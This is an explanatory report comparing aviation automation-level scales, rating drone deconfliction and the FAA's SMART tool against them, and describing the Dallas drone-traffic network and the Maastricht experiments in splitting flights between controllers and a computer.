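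The grouping has the problem that the warning describes. A drone that stays clear of other aircraft at level 4 but leaves its flight path to the pilot at level 2 fits neither of the first two groups. JARUS also asks, without answering, whether a level 3 drone that enters legacy airspace would have to "downgrade" itself. The white paper is also inconsistent about where the main boundary lies. One passage describes levels 0 to 3 as centred on people and levels 4 and 5 as centred on systems, but the grouping a page later puts levels 3 and 4 together.

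None of this is binding until a national authority adopts it. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) offers such an authority a working method that, unlike the other scales, assesses the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators at each level. The SESAR JU and EASA scales mostly describe one person and one system.

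### Similar numbers for other things

Four more scales turn up in the same discussions and look much the same on a slide. Their numbers rise for other reasons.

SESAR JU introduced the U-space phases, U1 to U4, in 2017 to describe which services drone operators can get. U1 brings registration, identification and geofencing, which keeps drones out of closed areas. U2 adds flight planning and approval, tracking and strategic deconfliction. U3 adds help with conflicts during flight and capacity management in busy areas, and U4 brings full integration with crewed aviation. Automation tends to rise with the services, and U4 is assumed to be highly automated. But the phases are defined by service, so staff who approved flight plans by telephone would also be providing a U2 service. EU law does not refer to the phases.

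NASA's technical capability levels were four stages of a drone traffic research programme that ran test flights from 2015 to 2019. At each stage, researchers tested the system in a harder environment, from remote, sparsely populated land to the middle of a city. A higher level therefore meant that they had shown the system working in a harder environment, but a function could be equally automatic at every stage.

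NASA's other scale is for air taxis. Goodrich and Theodore's *Description of the NASA Urban Air Mobility Maturity Level (UML) Scale* divides the growth of a city's passenger service into six levels. The first comes before commercial flights begin, when an aircraft is close to certification. The other five combine how many aircraft are in the air at once, how complex the operations are, and how far the system relies on automation. Fewer than 100 aircraft over a city counts as low density, and thousands count as high.

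The third attribute is a scale of automation with five steps. At the lowest step, automation assists people, who keep full responsibility for safety. At the middle step, nobody needs to watch for failures of certain assured functions, although a pilot still oversees each aircraft. At the highest step, nobody continuously monitors the system for safety or efficiency. The maturity level combines this attribute with the other two, but the three can change independently. Goodrich and Theodore acknowledge that a city with reliably clear skies could reach the traffic density of level 4 without aircraft that can fly in cloud, which level 4 also requires. Some developers plan to go almost directly to remote pilots, which matches the automation of level 4 or higher, while the rest of their service is still at an early stage. The four-stage profiles have the same ranking problem, with information and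 action in place of traffic and weather.

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) quotes four modes of operation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines for unmanned vehicles of all kinds. In remote control, the operator steers continuously while watching the vehicle directly. In teleoperation, the operator works from sensor feedback such as video. A semi-autonomous vehicle operates on its own between interactions with a person, and a fully autonomous one completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

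Moving from remote control to teleoperation changes how the operator sees the vehicle but does not require the machine to do more. By this definition, a parcel drone beyond the pilot's sight cannot be in remote control, however much the pilot steers. NIST also allows an autonomous vehicle to receive its mission from another system. A drone could therefore be fully autonomous whether a person or a supplier's software had cleared its route of conflicts, so its mode gives little information about who manages the traffic.

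| Scale | What it rates | Who assigns the rating | Levels | What changes between levels | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESAR | Europe's air traffic management | SESAR JU, as targets for a date | 0, then roles at 1 to 4 | How much the controller decides | None directly; guides research and investment |
| EASA | A system that uses AI | The applicant, with EASA's review | 0 to 3, with 1 to 3 each split in two | What the AI decides and how closely a person oversees it | Special conditions for single products; general rules proposed |
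| JARUS | One function of a drone operation | Those who evaluate the operation | 0 to 5 | Who performs the function and whether a person must watch | None until an authority adopts it |
| U-space | Services available to drones | Planners of the service | U1 to U4 | Which services exist | None; EU law lists required services separately |
| NASA technical capability | A research system for drone traffic | NASA | 4 | Difficulty of the surroundings | None |
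| NASA urban air mobility | A city's air taxi system | Analysts in government and industry | 6 | Traffic, complexity and reliance on automation together | None |
| NIST | An unmanned vehicle on a mission | Developers and analysts | 4 modes | How the operator controls the vehicle | None |

### Two systems to rate

Two systems now in service make a useful test, because one decides by itself and the other advises. The first is strategic deconfliction between drone companies, as in company B's delayed take-off. In 2024 JARUS described this kind of sharing between operators as a future development, but companies around Dallas already do it.

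The second is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), which the FAA is introducing for airline traffic. DroneXL's *FAA Awards SMART Air Traffic Contract to Air Space Intelligence* (2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, beat Palantir and Thales to a 12-year, $875 million contract, which the FAA announced on 22 June. The company will replace the data system behind the FAA's national command centre, and SMART runs inside the replacement.

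SMART's users are traffic managers, whose job differs from that of controllers. They look hours ahead and delay or reroute some flights when an airport or sector is about to receive more than it can handle. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that SMART combines roughly 200 data streams to help these managers anticipate congestion and weather disruption. Airways Magazine's *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* called it a predictive layer for rebalancing schedules before flights push back.

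SMART's first users were at airports around Washington in September, according to Graham (2026) in *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*. An earlier plan was to begin with a demonstration in high-level airspace between airports, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. The FAA's launch notice, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes SMART's output as recommendations, and its ratings depend largely on that description.

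Air Space Intelligence claims that its existing product for airlines is involved in more than 40 per cent of US air traffic. DroneXL objects that this figure measures reach, not control, because airline dispatchers can consult the product without following its advice. A tool can therefore be involved in almost every flight and still have a low level of automation.

| Scale | Strategic deconfliction (company B) | SMART |
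|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, choosing an action | 8, or 7 if the software always reports | 4 if it recommends one plan, 3 if it offers a few |
| SESAR | 4 at the nearest | 2 if it proposes a best plan, 1 if it lays out the options |
| EASA | None for conventional software; 3 if it uses AI | 1 |
| JARUS | 4, or 5 if nobody can intervene | 1, if the scale applies |
| U-space | U2 | Does not apply |
| NASA technical capability | No rating for a single service | Does not apply |
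| NASA urban air mobility | One ingredient of medium complexity | Does not apply |
| NIST | Does not apply | Does not apply |

These ratings were made for this comparison, since neither the FAA nor the companies have published any. JARUS designed its scale for drones, so it applies only loosely to SMART.

### Where the ratings disagree

On the ten-level, SESAR and JARUS scales, company B's software ranks above SMART. On EASA's scale, SMART has a level even though a person makes the decision. Company B's software decides without a person, but it has no EASA level because it compares blocks of air and picks a delay by fixed rules. EASA created its framework for machine-learning systems, which need extra evidence because their behaviour depends on the data they learned from. Conventional software has its own safety requirements. Anyone who reads EASA's levels as a ranking of how much machines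 control will therefore wrongly place SMART above company B's software.

The definition of AI may also change. EASA's June 2026 draft includes symbolic AI, which could conceivably cover a planner that reasons with explicit rules. If EASA decided that it did, company B's program would go from no level to level 3 with no change to its code. SESAR JU's roadmap avoids this problem by matching its levels to EASA's only for automation that uses AI.

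Company B is at level 4 on both the SESAR and JARUS scales, but people have different jobs at the two levels. SESAR's safeguarder supervises the system, whereas at JARUS's level 4 someone must be available but doesn't have to watch. Company B's staff fit the JARUS description much better, because the software delays the drone without anyone looking at the plan. SESAR's level 4 is only the nearest fit, since the company may not have anyone supervising the system.

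SMART can be rated in two ways on SESAR's scale alone. As a tool, it belongs at level 1 or 2. Yet SESAR JU expects European flow planners to be using machine learning by 2030 in a system that is still at level 0. Both ratings are reasonable because the first describes what a single tool does for its user and the second describes the whole network, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a level 2 product to an agency whose system is at level 0.

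SMART looks less automated on JARUS's scale, where it is at level 1, than on the ten-level scale, where it is at level 4. Both ratings describe the same arrangement, in which the software advises and a traffic manager decides. JARUS numbers its levels mainly by who performs a function, so software that only supplies information or advice stays at level 1 however sophisticated the advice is. The ten-level scale spreads such software over three levels.

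The 2 in Company B's U2 refers only to the phase in which SESAR's planners expected the service to arrive. It is the most misleading of these numbers if read as a level of automation, because it suggests the lower middle of a scale although the function runs with almost no human involvement.

Even the agreement that company B's software is more automated than SMART is open to doubt. Company B's profile across the four stages is (8, 8, 8, 8). If SMART shows traffic managers everything it gathers and always reports what it finds, its profile is about (7, 7, 4, 1), which is lower at every stage. But with 200 streams of data, SMART may well show its users only what it judges important, which would raise its first number to 9. The two systems could then not be ranked, because SMART would do more than company B's software to decide what people see but would be less automated at the other three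 stages.

Company B's rating also depends on the two companies not having to negotiate. If they had to, and staff at both compared the options and settled on a plan, the choice of action would drop to JARUS's level 1 or 2, even with the same software on the same morning.

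## Control spread across companies, authorities and aircraft

Company B's software was rated as a single machine working with at most one person, although several organisations contributed to the delay of B's drone. Company A, the two suppliers and B itself all followed a first come, first served rule that none of them could change alone. An inspector can learn from a rating of 8 that no person made the decision, but not which organisation's machine made it.

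The locus of control is the part of the network that performs a function, which may be a central authority, a service supplier, an operator or the aircraft itself. In *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, Idris, Dao and colleagues at NASA (2020) gave it a scale separate from automation. They wanted to know what stands in the way of a traffic system that depends less on controllers, and they saw two ways to relieve controllers: giving work to machines, and giving it to other organisations and aircraft.

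### Four loci and four automation levels

The locus scale has four steps:

- Centralized: the public air traffic authority performs the function.
- Collaborative: the authority performs it, with input from others such as operators.
- Delegated: operators, suppliers or aircraft perform it, while the authority keeps some rules and oversight.
- Distributed: operators, suppliers or aircraft perform it and no authority is involved.

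The automation scale shortens the older lists. Under human control, a person does the work by hand. Under shared control, a person and a machine do it together, for instance when software advises and the person decides. Under supervisory control, the machine does it while a person watches, as A's pilot does. Under machine control, the machine works alone and involves a person only when it decides to.

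Combining the two scales gives 16 cells, and each function can be in a different one. The steps of the delivery story fall into these cells roughly as follows.

| | Centralized | Collaborative | Delegated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | FAA staff decide on a flight above the preset ceiling | – | Helicopter pilot looks out for drones | – |
| Shared control | – | – | Ambulance staff request the reservation and software sends it out; A's pilot chooses a response after an alert | – |
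| Supervisory control | – | – | A's pilot watches the drone fly its route | – |
| Machine control | Software approves a flight below the ceiling | – | B's software delays take-off; A's preset rule chooses a response; A's drone turns away by itself | – |

Some of these placements are debatable. The two FAA approvals could move to the collaborative column, since an operator's request to fly near an airport is arguably a form of input. The distributed column stays empty because the FAA writes the rules for every flight, including flights it receives no data about.

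The delegated column includes a supplier's software, a remote pilot, a drone and a helicopter pilot, because the scale measures how far the authority has withdrawn and does not distinguish between the parties that took over. Idris and colleagues therefore also list five kinds of agent that might do the work: aircraft, operators, public providers of air traffic services, private service suppliers and passengers. The list includes passengers because they might be able to change an air taxi's route during the trip.

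Both additions matter for company B. Suppose the FAA ran one computer that collected every plan and delayed B's drone by the same minute. The profile would still be (8, 8, 8, 8), and B's staff might notice no difference, but the function would have moved from delegated to centralized. The FAA would be accountable for a wrong delay, it could rewrite the rule without asking the companies, and a breakdown of its computer would delay everyone.

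Around Dallas, Wing, DroneUp and Zipline run their own traffic services, while the delivery company Manna uses ANRA's, according to Commercial UAV News' *A Closer Look at the Dallas Fort Worth UTM Key Site*. The two arrangements differ only in who runs the service. Both are delegated and can run under machine control, so they fall in the same cell. But Wing can repair a faulty conflict check itself, while Manna has to rely on ANRA to do it.

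Idris and colleagues use "autonomy" for movement along either axis, which again makes ranking a problem. Of the 120 pairs of cells, 36 have no order, because one cell is higher on automation and the other is further from the centre. The FAA's automatic height check and the helicopter pilot's lookout are such a pair. Ranking them requires deciding whether independence from people or from the authority counts for more.

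The framework has three further dimensions. Cognitive activity divides each function into much the same four stages as the 2000 model, so one organisation may gather information and another plan the solution. Learning rises from skill through rules and knowledge to expertise. Acknowledging a routine instruction takes skill, while finding somewhere to land after every engine has failed takes expertise. Uncertainty rises from perfectly predictable conditions to events nobody foresaw.

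Company B's rule-based software works in conditions its designers could predict. The ambulance helicopter's flight is one step higher on the uncertainty scale, among events that people know about but have not modelled. It might therefore be reasonable to leave control to the same planning software on a quiet morning but supervise it more closely after a crash on the main road.

A single function has 65,536 possible arrangements, because each of its four activities can fall into any of 16 cells, and that count doesn't include which companies are involved. This is far too many for a grading system. The NASA team instead used the framework as a checklist for finding problems. Several of the problems they listed concern dealings between organisations: unclear responsibility, companies that game the rules, and negotiations that deadlock.

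### The shared airspace around Dallas

In 2023 the FAA added the risk of collisions between drones to its drone safety policy. Delivery areas in North Texas were beginning to overlap at the time, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a Virginia Tech report. Manna and Wing flew the first operational flights to use automatic coordination on 25 June 2024, with ANRA as a supplier, according to Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on*. By mid-2025 the network had 13 participants and supported flights in five states.

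The suppliers check for conflicts themselves, and no central computer decides whose flight is better. They share a directory, called the discovery and synchronization service, which keeps their information about the airspace consistent. B's supplier uses the directory to find other plans near the route, gets the details from the suppliers concerned and looks for overlaps in space and time. It then submits B's plan with version numbers that prove it checked against the latest information. If another plan was recorded first, the numbers are out of date and B's supplier has to check again.

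The FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (slides, August 2023) leaves the operator to adjust the flight if there is a conflict, but in daily use software also makes these adjustments. Flytrex, a drone food delivery company, reports that its system and Wing's adjust flight paths without manual coordination between the two companies.

The early network had no live warnings of straying drones. A second FAA presentation under the same title, from November 2023, shows that participants would at first monitor conformance only in aggregate, by measuring how well drones keep to their plans over many flights. These measurements can reveal a careless operator, but they come too late to warn nearby drones.

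FAA officials started the trial with one priority level for all operations. They also listed flights that might later need precedence, including emergencies, air ambulances, law enforcement, search and rescue, and military operations. Until they gained it, a police department that filed its flight second would have to plan around a parcel delivery filed first. This became a practical matter in December 2024, when the FAA added ANRA's coordination service to the Arlington police department's permission to fly.

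Filing order can also favour one kind of business over another. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites earlier research in which some fleets were delayed more than others depending on when they filed their plans. For example, a pharmacy with a fixed daily round can file earlier than a restaurant, which has to wait for customers to order.

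The companies have since worked on a second priority level. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft product document from DroneUp, describes version 2.0 of the network's shared rules, which DroneUp had to support by 6 March 2026. Version 2.0 divides plans into low and high priority. A high-priority plan may overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority drone is already flying. To use the high level, an operator must submit a justification to an industry committee. Permission to overlap does not itself separate the two drones, so the operators still need a way to keep them apart.

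Two levels may not be enough. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that NASA researchers consider the right number an open question, since too few levels would be inflexible and too many would be hard to manage. HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America’s Public Safety Drone Programs* notes that priority between public safety and delivery flights has had only limited testing. The standards body ASTM has put priority, negotiation and fairness on the agenda for a revision of the technical standard that the network uses.

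The participants govern much of this themselves. Their agreement covers disputes and the admission of newcomers. Virginia Tech News' *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) describes an operational committee that handles administration and admissions, and a technical committee, co-chaired by a Flytrex product manager, that handles new features. Changing the governance framework takes 90 days. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports the FAA's view, based on observing the Texas trial, that industry can effectively govern many aspects of such a system. Competing companies therefore write many of the working rules for their own machines, under FAA oversight.

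Companies also depend on each other's computers, so a fault at one can keep another's drones on the ground even when the second company's software and pilot are working properly. Butterworth-Hayes reports that, while suppliers were still qualifying to join the network, one company's system failure in some cases prevented the authorisation of new flights elsewhere in it. Industry participants said these cases were very rare and quickly dealt with.

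The published traffic figures come from Flytrex. Its June 2026 announcement, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), gives a headline figure of nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators. The detailed figures cover January and February, when Flytrex and Wing together made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie. At Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The network had 17 participants by then.

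The headline figure of around 10,000 flights a month by June is believable, although the 8,000 flights in January and February average only 4,000 a month. The company says daily flights rose by 215 per cent from January to February. If the active days were split evenly between the two months, February alone would have had about 6,000 flights.

Flytrex also reports that the system removed every conflict between plans. This is good evidence that the software works at this volume, but weaker evidence about how well the companies share the airspace, because the announcement omits how many flights had to wait or take a longer route and how often each company gave way.

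### Forty plans in thirty seconds

Traffic volume is also still low. Spread over the 31 days of operation and the roughly ten hours a day when both companies were flying, 8,000 flights average about 26 an hour across the two sites, or about one every two minutes. In the Jessen simulation that delayed an airborne drone's new plan, 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, nearly 200 times that rate. A sudden restriction, say for a VIP visit, could produce such a burst even in a network with little traffic on average.

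Jessen, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, built a working copy of a drone traffic network on a single server, with two suppliers, the shared directory and a gateway for the regulator. The first experiment fitted the 40 new plans into progressively shorter windows. If a check became outdated, the supplier could restart it, with a limit of five attempts per flight. The 95th percentile for check time was nearly 30 seconds.

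In the second experiment, Jessen kept the plans the same, slowed one supplier's connection to the directory, and tracked a flight from the other supplier. When the two connections were equally fast, the network always rejected the flight. As the first supplier's connection got slower, the network accepted the flight more often.

The two flights that Jessen compared were linked only through other flights and did not conflict directly. Suppose flight X conflicts with Y, and Y conflicts with Z, but X and Z are far apart. If Y is filed first, X is rejected. If Z is filed first, Y is rejected and X can fly. The operator of X may therefore lose its slot because of the order in which two other companies filed, which it never learns about.

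Every machine in the second experiment had the same level of automation in every run, and no person took part. The order in which messages reached the directory changed between runs, and that order decided who could fly. Idris and colleagues had listed such race conditions among the risks of spreading decisions over many agents.

Jessen takes the results, which come from a single scenario, as a sign that the network needs a way to synchronise or prioritise plans when many arrive together. One such method, a queue, would also shift some control to whoever runs it, although the process would be just as automatic as before.

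### Before take-off or in flight

All of this coordination is between flight plans. The current version of the ASTM standard concentrates on such strategic functions, so it offers little help once two drones are about to meet. Dynamic deconfliction instead resolves conflicts as they develop in flight. Aviation Week reported in October 2026 that Wing and Robinson Helicopter disagreed over the two methods. Wing plans its flights through its own traffic service, while Robinson builds helicopters whose pilots need not file a plan with any drone supplier.

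Strategic deconfliction is quick and takes little effort when everyone flying nearby has filed a plan. It cannot prevent a conflict with a helicopter whose pilot has not filed one, or with a drone that the wind has pushed off its route. Resolving conflicts in flight can handle both cases, but only if something detects the other aircraft. Drone companies told GAO that receivers for position broadcasts work best, but these miss any aircraft that does not broadcast. Aircraft and birds can look alike on camera, and microphones pick up wind and motorway noise.

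NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes strategic deconfliction as the first layer in the agency's concept for drone traffic, so it is meant to work together with in-flight avoidance. It is harder to decide how much each method must handle as traffic grows, and who should run the avoidance in flight. GAO met one operator whose staff watch nearby aircraft from an operations centre and direct the drones away from them. Another company's drones turn away by themselves once they detect an aircraft from its broadcast or its sound.

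A third possibility is a computer on the ground that directs everyone's drones. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* covers a company that is developing such a "digital air traffic controller". Skypuzzler, which would profit if regulators agreed, says its system could provide what busier skies will need. Daleo (2026), in *Next-Generation Traffic Control in the National Airspace System*, reports similar calls for a separate digital control system for drones, and criticism that first come, first served planning is inefficient.

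The drone that turns by itself and the digital controller could both count as machine control. In the first design, each company's aircraft makes its own decisions, while in the second, every company has to obey a computer that belongs to someone else. A regulator who asked only for "a higher level of automation" would not have specified which design to use.

Pilots of crewed aircraft have a related complaint about the FAA's proposed right-of-way rules. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, told the agency that broadcasts should not be the only means of separating aircraft or determining who gives way. It objected that drone operators would escape the "shared responsibility that all other aircraft operators assume". The dispute is over who must act to avoid a collision, and making drones more automatic would not settle it.

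### A level for each party

A defender of levels can answer that each party can have its own level, so nobody has to assign one to the whole network. When the ambulance service reserves airspace, for example, its staff and software share control, the suppliers' machines pass on the message automatically, and company A's pilot decides with the aid of an alert. Idris and colleagues allow for this, since they treat each agent as a possible team of people and machines.

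Separate levels are an improvement because they show which organisation relies on a person and when, and so where a screen, training or a second member of staff might be needed. They are enough for a company that wants to redesign its own control room, and would nearly be enough for a sector in which one controller makes every decision about priority.

Levels of automation leave out the rules between the parties. For example, a police drone may file its flight plan after a parcel drone has filed. If all flights have the same priority, the police drone has to plan around the parcel drone. Under version 2.0 of the shared rules, with the committee's approval, its plan may overlap the parcel drone's. This change gives the police access to airspace that the parcel company used to hold by filing first, but the levels of the police software, the parcel company's software and both suppliers could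 stay exactly the same.

Levels of automation can fairly describe the committee's work if making priority rules counts as a separate function. People perform that function under authority delegated by the FAA, so it is under human control. But the levels don't specify which flights a rule binds, who may claim an exception or what happens when a supplier fails, so someone still has to write these down separately.

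A plain sentence describes company B's delay better than a list of levels does: B's software held the drone for a minute without anyone's approval because A's plan was in the directory first, under rules that the companies maintain together and the FAA oversees.

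## Dividing flights between a controller and a computer

The scales described so far divide up a job. For example, a computer finds the conflict and a controller solves it. A control centre could instead divide up the aircraft, so that a controller would do the whole job for some flights and a computer would do it for the others, in the same airspace at the same time. This arrangement, called flight-based allocation, breaks the condition that the allocation divides functions. The level of automation may be near the bottom of the scale for one aircraft and near the top for the next.

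The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre plans to divide flights between its controllers and a computer. The centre belongs to EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental air traffic organisation, and handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. EUROCONTROL (2026) counted 1,829,242 flights there in 2025. Under a project called ARGOS, the computer would take the "basic" flights, such as an airliner crossing the area at a constant height. Controllers would keep the complex ones, which change height or may meet several other aircraft.

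ARGOS extends flight-centric control, in which a controller is responsible for particular flights across a large area instead of all flights in one sector. In *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams*, Finck, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), traces flight-centric control to a 2001 proposal for air traffic control without sectors. Flight-based allocation assigns some flights to a computer instead of a second controller.

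### The argument against automating function by function

Most plans for air traffic control raise the level of automation for all flights at once, one function at a time. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that this makes the controller and the computer work in sequence. When the computer proposes a climb, the controller has to check that it is safe by looking at the same aircraft and predicting the same paths, which can take as long as finding a solution from scratch, or longer. The controller ends up supervising the computer as an instructor supervises a trainee, and much of the expected saving in work is lost.

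As engineers automate more functions, the controller has less to do until a problem arises that the computer can't handle. The controller must then take over a difficult situation after a long spell of watching, and in many laboratory studies people do this badly. If the centre instead divides the flights between the controller and the computer, the controller keeps practising every part of the job on fewer aircraft, and nobody has to approve the computer's decisions about the other flights.

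Carmakers have tried two routes to automation. Tesla has gradually added functions to its driver assistance, while Waymo runs highly automated cars only in limited areas. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of development, calls the gradual route Path A and the restricted one Path B, and marks Path B as the centre's choice.

De Rooij's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), plots the two paths on a chart with the level of automation on the horizontal axis and the share of flights on the vertical axis. On Path A, a single point represents all the flights and moves to the right. Path B has two points, one for flights at a low level of automation and one for flights at a high level, and flights move from the low level to the high one. A single level of automation gives a horizontal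 position on this chart but leaves out the share of flights.

The argument is weakest on responsibility. A controller who is responsible for the computer's flights has a good reason to keep checking them, and then the two are working one after the other again. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst acknowledge that legal and certification rules don't yet let software decide and act by itself in air traffic control, so responsibility stays with the controller. Flight-based allocation could still keep the controller's skills in practice under these rules, but it can't end the need for supervision until someone else is responsible for the computer's flights.

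### When a conflict involves both

Suppose a controller is guiding an airliner climbing out of Amsterdam, and the computer is guiding another crossing above it. If the two flight paths meet, researchers call this a mixed conflict, because neither the controller nor the computer is in charge of both aircraft.

When a flight managed by the computer conflicts with one managed by the controller, the simplest rule is that the controller always resolves it. The controller can then stick to a plan that the computer doesn't know about, but still has to think about an aircraft that was handed over to avoid that work. Alternatively, the computer could steer its flights clear of all others. But a controller who has spotted the same conflict may also act, and the two could keep reacting to each other.

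The same problem arises between two human controllers in flight-centric control. Finck describes an algorithm that uses the geometry of the conflict and the fuel, distance and time involved to determine which aircraft a change would affect less. That aircraft's controller has to resolve the conflict, while the other only watches. This works less well between a person and a computer because their knowledge and planning differ so much.

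It may be better to prevent mixed conflicts by having the same party, either the controller or the computer, handle flights that are likely to meet. De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, expected a good allocation to start with flights that need little monitoring or thought.

### Six controllers and 104 flights

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst tested the idea with six Maastricht controllers, who averaged nearly 15 years of experience. Each worked alone at a simulator that covered two neighbouring sectors, Delta and Jever, above the Netherlands and part of Germany. The scenario lasted 95 minutes, and the first five simulated a handover from an earlier shift. It included 104 flights from an ordinary day in February 2020, with about 21 in the airspace at once. Of these 104, 67 left at the altitude they arrived at, 22 had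 to climb and 15 had to descend.

When a flight arrived, the controller either kept it or gave it to the computer, and could change that decision at any time. The computer followed simple rules to change its flights' heights, both to keep them apart and to bring them to the right height for the next sector. It could not turn an aircraft or send it on a shortcut, and it left the controller to resolve any conflict between one of its flights and one of the controller's. It displayed each clearance after issuing it but did not show what it would do next.

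The colour of each arriving flight suggested who should take it. The suggestions followed a different rule for each controller, and nobody told the controllers what their rule was.

| Controller | Flights suggested for the computer | What the controller did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those that change height by more than 2,000 feet | Gave the computer 83 per cent of these flights' time, and 76 per cent of the other flights' time |
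| 2 | Those that change height by 2,000 feet or less | Gave it 97 per cent of these flights' time, and 66 per cent of the other flights' time |
| 3 | Those that enter through Jever | Gave it 95 per cent of flight time in Jever, and 46 per cent in Delta |
| 4 | Those that enter through Delta | Gave it nearly everything for about an hour, then took many flights back |
| 5 | None | Gave it at least half of the flights anyway |
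| 6 | All | Kept some flights for at least part of their route |

Only controller 3 made much effort to follow the suggestions. The others based their choices mainly on the surrounding traffic and the type of flight, and were most willing to hand over aircraft in level flight. Controller 4 described taking flights back as a test of the automation. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst suspect the controller was bored, which would count against a scheme meant to keep controllers engaged.

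Across all six, controllers held flights for 23 per cent of total flight time but issued 51 per cent of the clearances. Every three minutes they rated their workload from 0 to 100, and these ratings were not significantly linked to the share of flights the computer had. One likely reason is that controllers were still making about half of the decisions. Another is that the work was easy, since traffic was fairly light and nobody had to talk on the radio.

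All six controllers said they paid less attention to the computer's flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. This mostly did no harm, because they spotted possible mixed conflicts in good time. But in one such conflict, the aircraft got close enough to set off the short-term alert. The controller was surprised and said the computer's aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (the computer's flights were shown in blue).

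### Mostly automated by time, about half by decisions

The computer controlled 77 per cent of the traffic, measured by time, and made 49 per cent of the decisions, measured by clearances. Either figure could be used as a single measure of how automated this airspace was. Aircraft under a controller got about three and a half times as many clearances per minute of flight as aircraft under the computer.

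The published percentages also show where the gap came from. The computer issued 70 per cent of the altitude clearances and no others, which made up 49 per cent of all clearances. If *a* is the share of all clearances that concerned altitude, then 0.7*a* = 0.49, so *a* is 0.7. Out of every 100 clearances, 70 concerned altitude and 30 concerned the route. Controllers issued 21 of the altitude clearances and all 30 of the route clearances.

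If the computer had been able to issue those 30 route clearances, and controllers had left them all to it, the controllers' share would have dropped from 51 to 21 per cent, close to their 23 per cent of the flight time. So the gap came mostly from a job the computer couldn't do. To shorten a route, a controller had to take the aircraft, redirect it and give it back. Of the flights that changed hands, 43 per cent spent less than a minute with the controller. The experiment was meant to divide flights, but the controllers largely divided functions instead.

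An average level doesn't help either, because no flight in the experiment was at that level. On the ten-level scale for choosing an action, the computer's flights were at about level 7, since it acted and then displayed what it had done. The controllers' flights were at level 1. The average is 5.6 when weighted by time and 3.9 when weighted by clearances. These round to level 6, at which the computer announces an action and goes ahead unless the person objects, and level 4, at which it recommends one.

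### What the experiment leaves open

Each of the six controllers had a different rule, so any difference between two controllers could come from the rule or from the person. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst therefore describe what happened rather than test the rules against each other. Two of the six had no licence for the sectors they were controlling, and all six had only ten minutes of training.

The simulator also left out much of what makes the job hard. It had no wind, aircraft obeyed instantly, and the computer worked perfectly within its narrow abilities. Traffic was close to what a Maastricht controller handles today, so the experiment can't show whether the same staff could handle more. Ninety minutes is far too short to show whether controllers would keep skills they might otherwise lose over years.

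The experiment's most important limitation is that nobody worked with a computer that proposed solutions for every flight. It therefore doesn't test the argument for dividing flights, which is that doing so works better than raising levels function by function. The six experienced controllers did hand over most of the flight time when the traffic was easy. Their trust in the computer was very low after the training but had largely recovered by the end. All six estimated how much they had handed over to within eight percentage points.

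### Choosing which flights to hand over

The rules behind the suggestions may have been too crude to be useful to the controllers. For example, a flight that stays at one height can still cross the paths of three others. De Rooij therefore showed 15 Maastricht controllers still pictures of real traffic and asked them to rate how complex individual flights were and to mark the other aircraft that made each one complex.

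The controllers largely agreed about which aircraft mattered. The best predictors were how close the two flights would come and whether their heights overlapped. A statistical model using these and similar predictors identified 89 per cent of the aircraft that every controller had marked. The complexity ratings were much harder to predict. De Rooij tested a model on controllers whose ratings were not in its training data, and it accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation.

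A weak model may still be useful, because controllers agreed fairly well about which flights were very simple or very complex. De Rooij suggests giving the computer only the clearly simple flights and leaving the doubtful ones to the controller. Giving the computer a difficult flight is worse than having the controller handle an easy one, which is only a small nuisance.

For a final experiment, de Rooij recruited 14 controllers who held licences for the area over Belgium and Luxembourg. The computer could now issue shortcuts, and it warned of mixed conflicts it had noticed, although the controller still had to resolve them. This time the allocation was fixed at roughly half the flights each. Every controller worked through the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each of two rules:

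- The flow rule gave the computer the flights that changed height by less than 5,000 feet, plus those to and from Amsterdam.
- The interaction rule relied on a simulation of every flight's path, run in advance. Flights that were likely to come close to each other went to the same party.

The computer's share of flights was nearly the same under both rules, at 52 and 55 per cent over the first 20 minutes. Under the flow rule, eight of the 14 controllers got a short-term alert that two aircraft were about to come too close, but none did under the interaction rule. Controllers also spent less effort checking mixed pairs under the interaction rule. Nine preferred the interaction rule and two preferred the flow rule.

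The alerts are weaker evidence for the interaction rule than they look. They came mainly from one situation, in which the computer brought Amsterdam arrivals down late, into the path of a westbound flight. Controllers would have brought them down earlier because of an agreement with the neighbouring control centre, which de Rooij had not programmed into the computer. The interaction rule gave controllers the Amsterdam traffic, which the computer handled worst. The total distance flown hardly changed, and workload differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the flow rule left controllers with many more flights.

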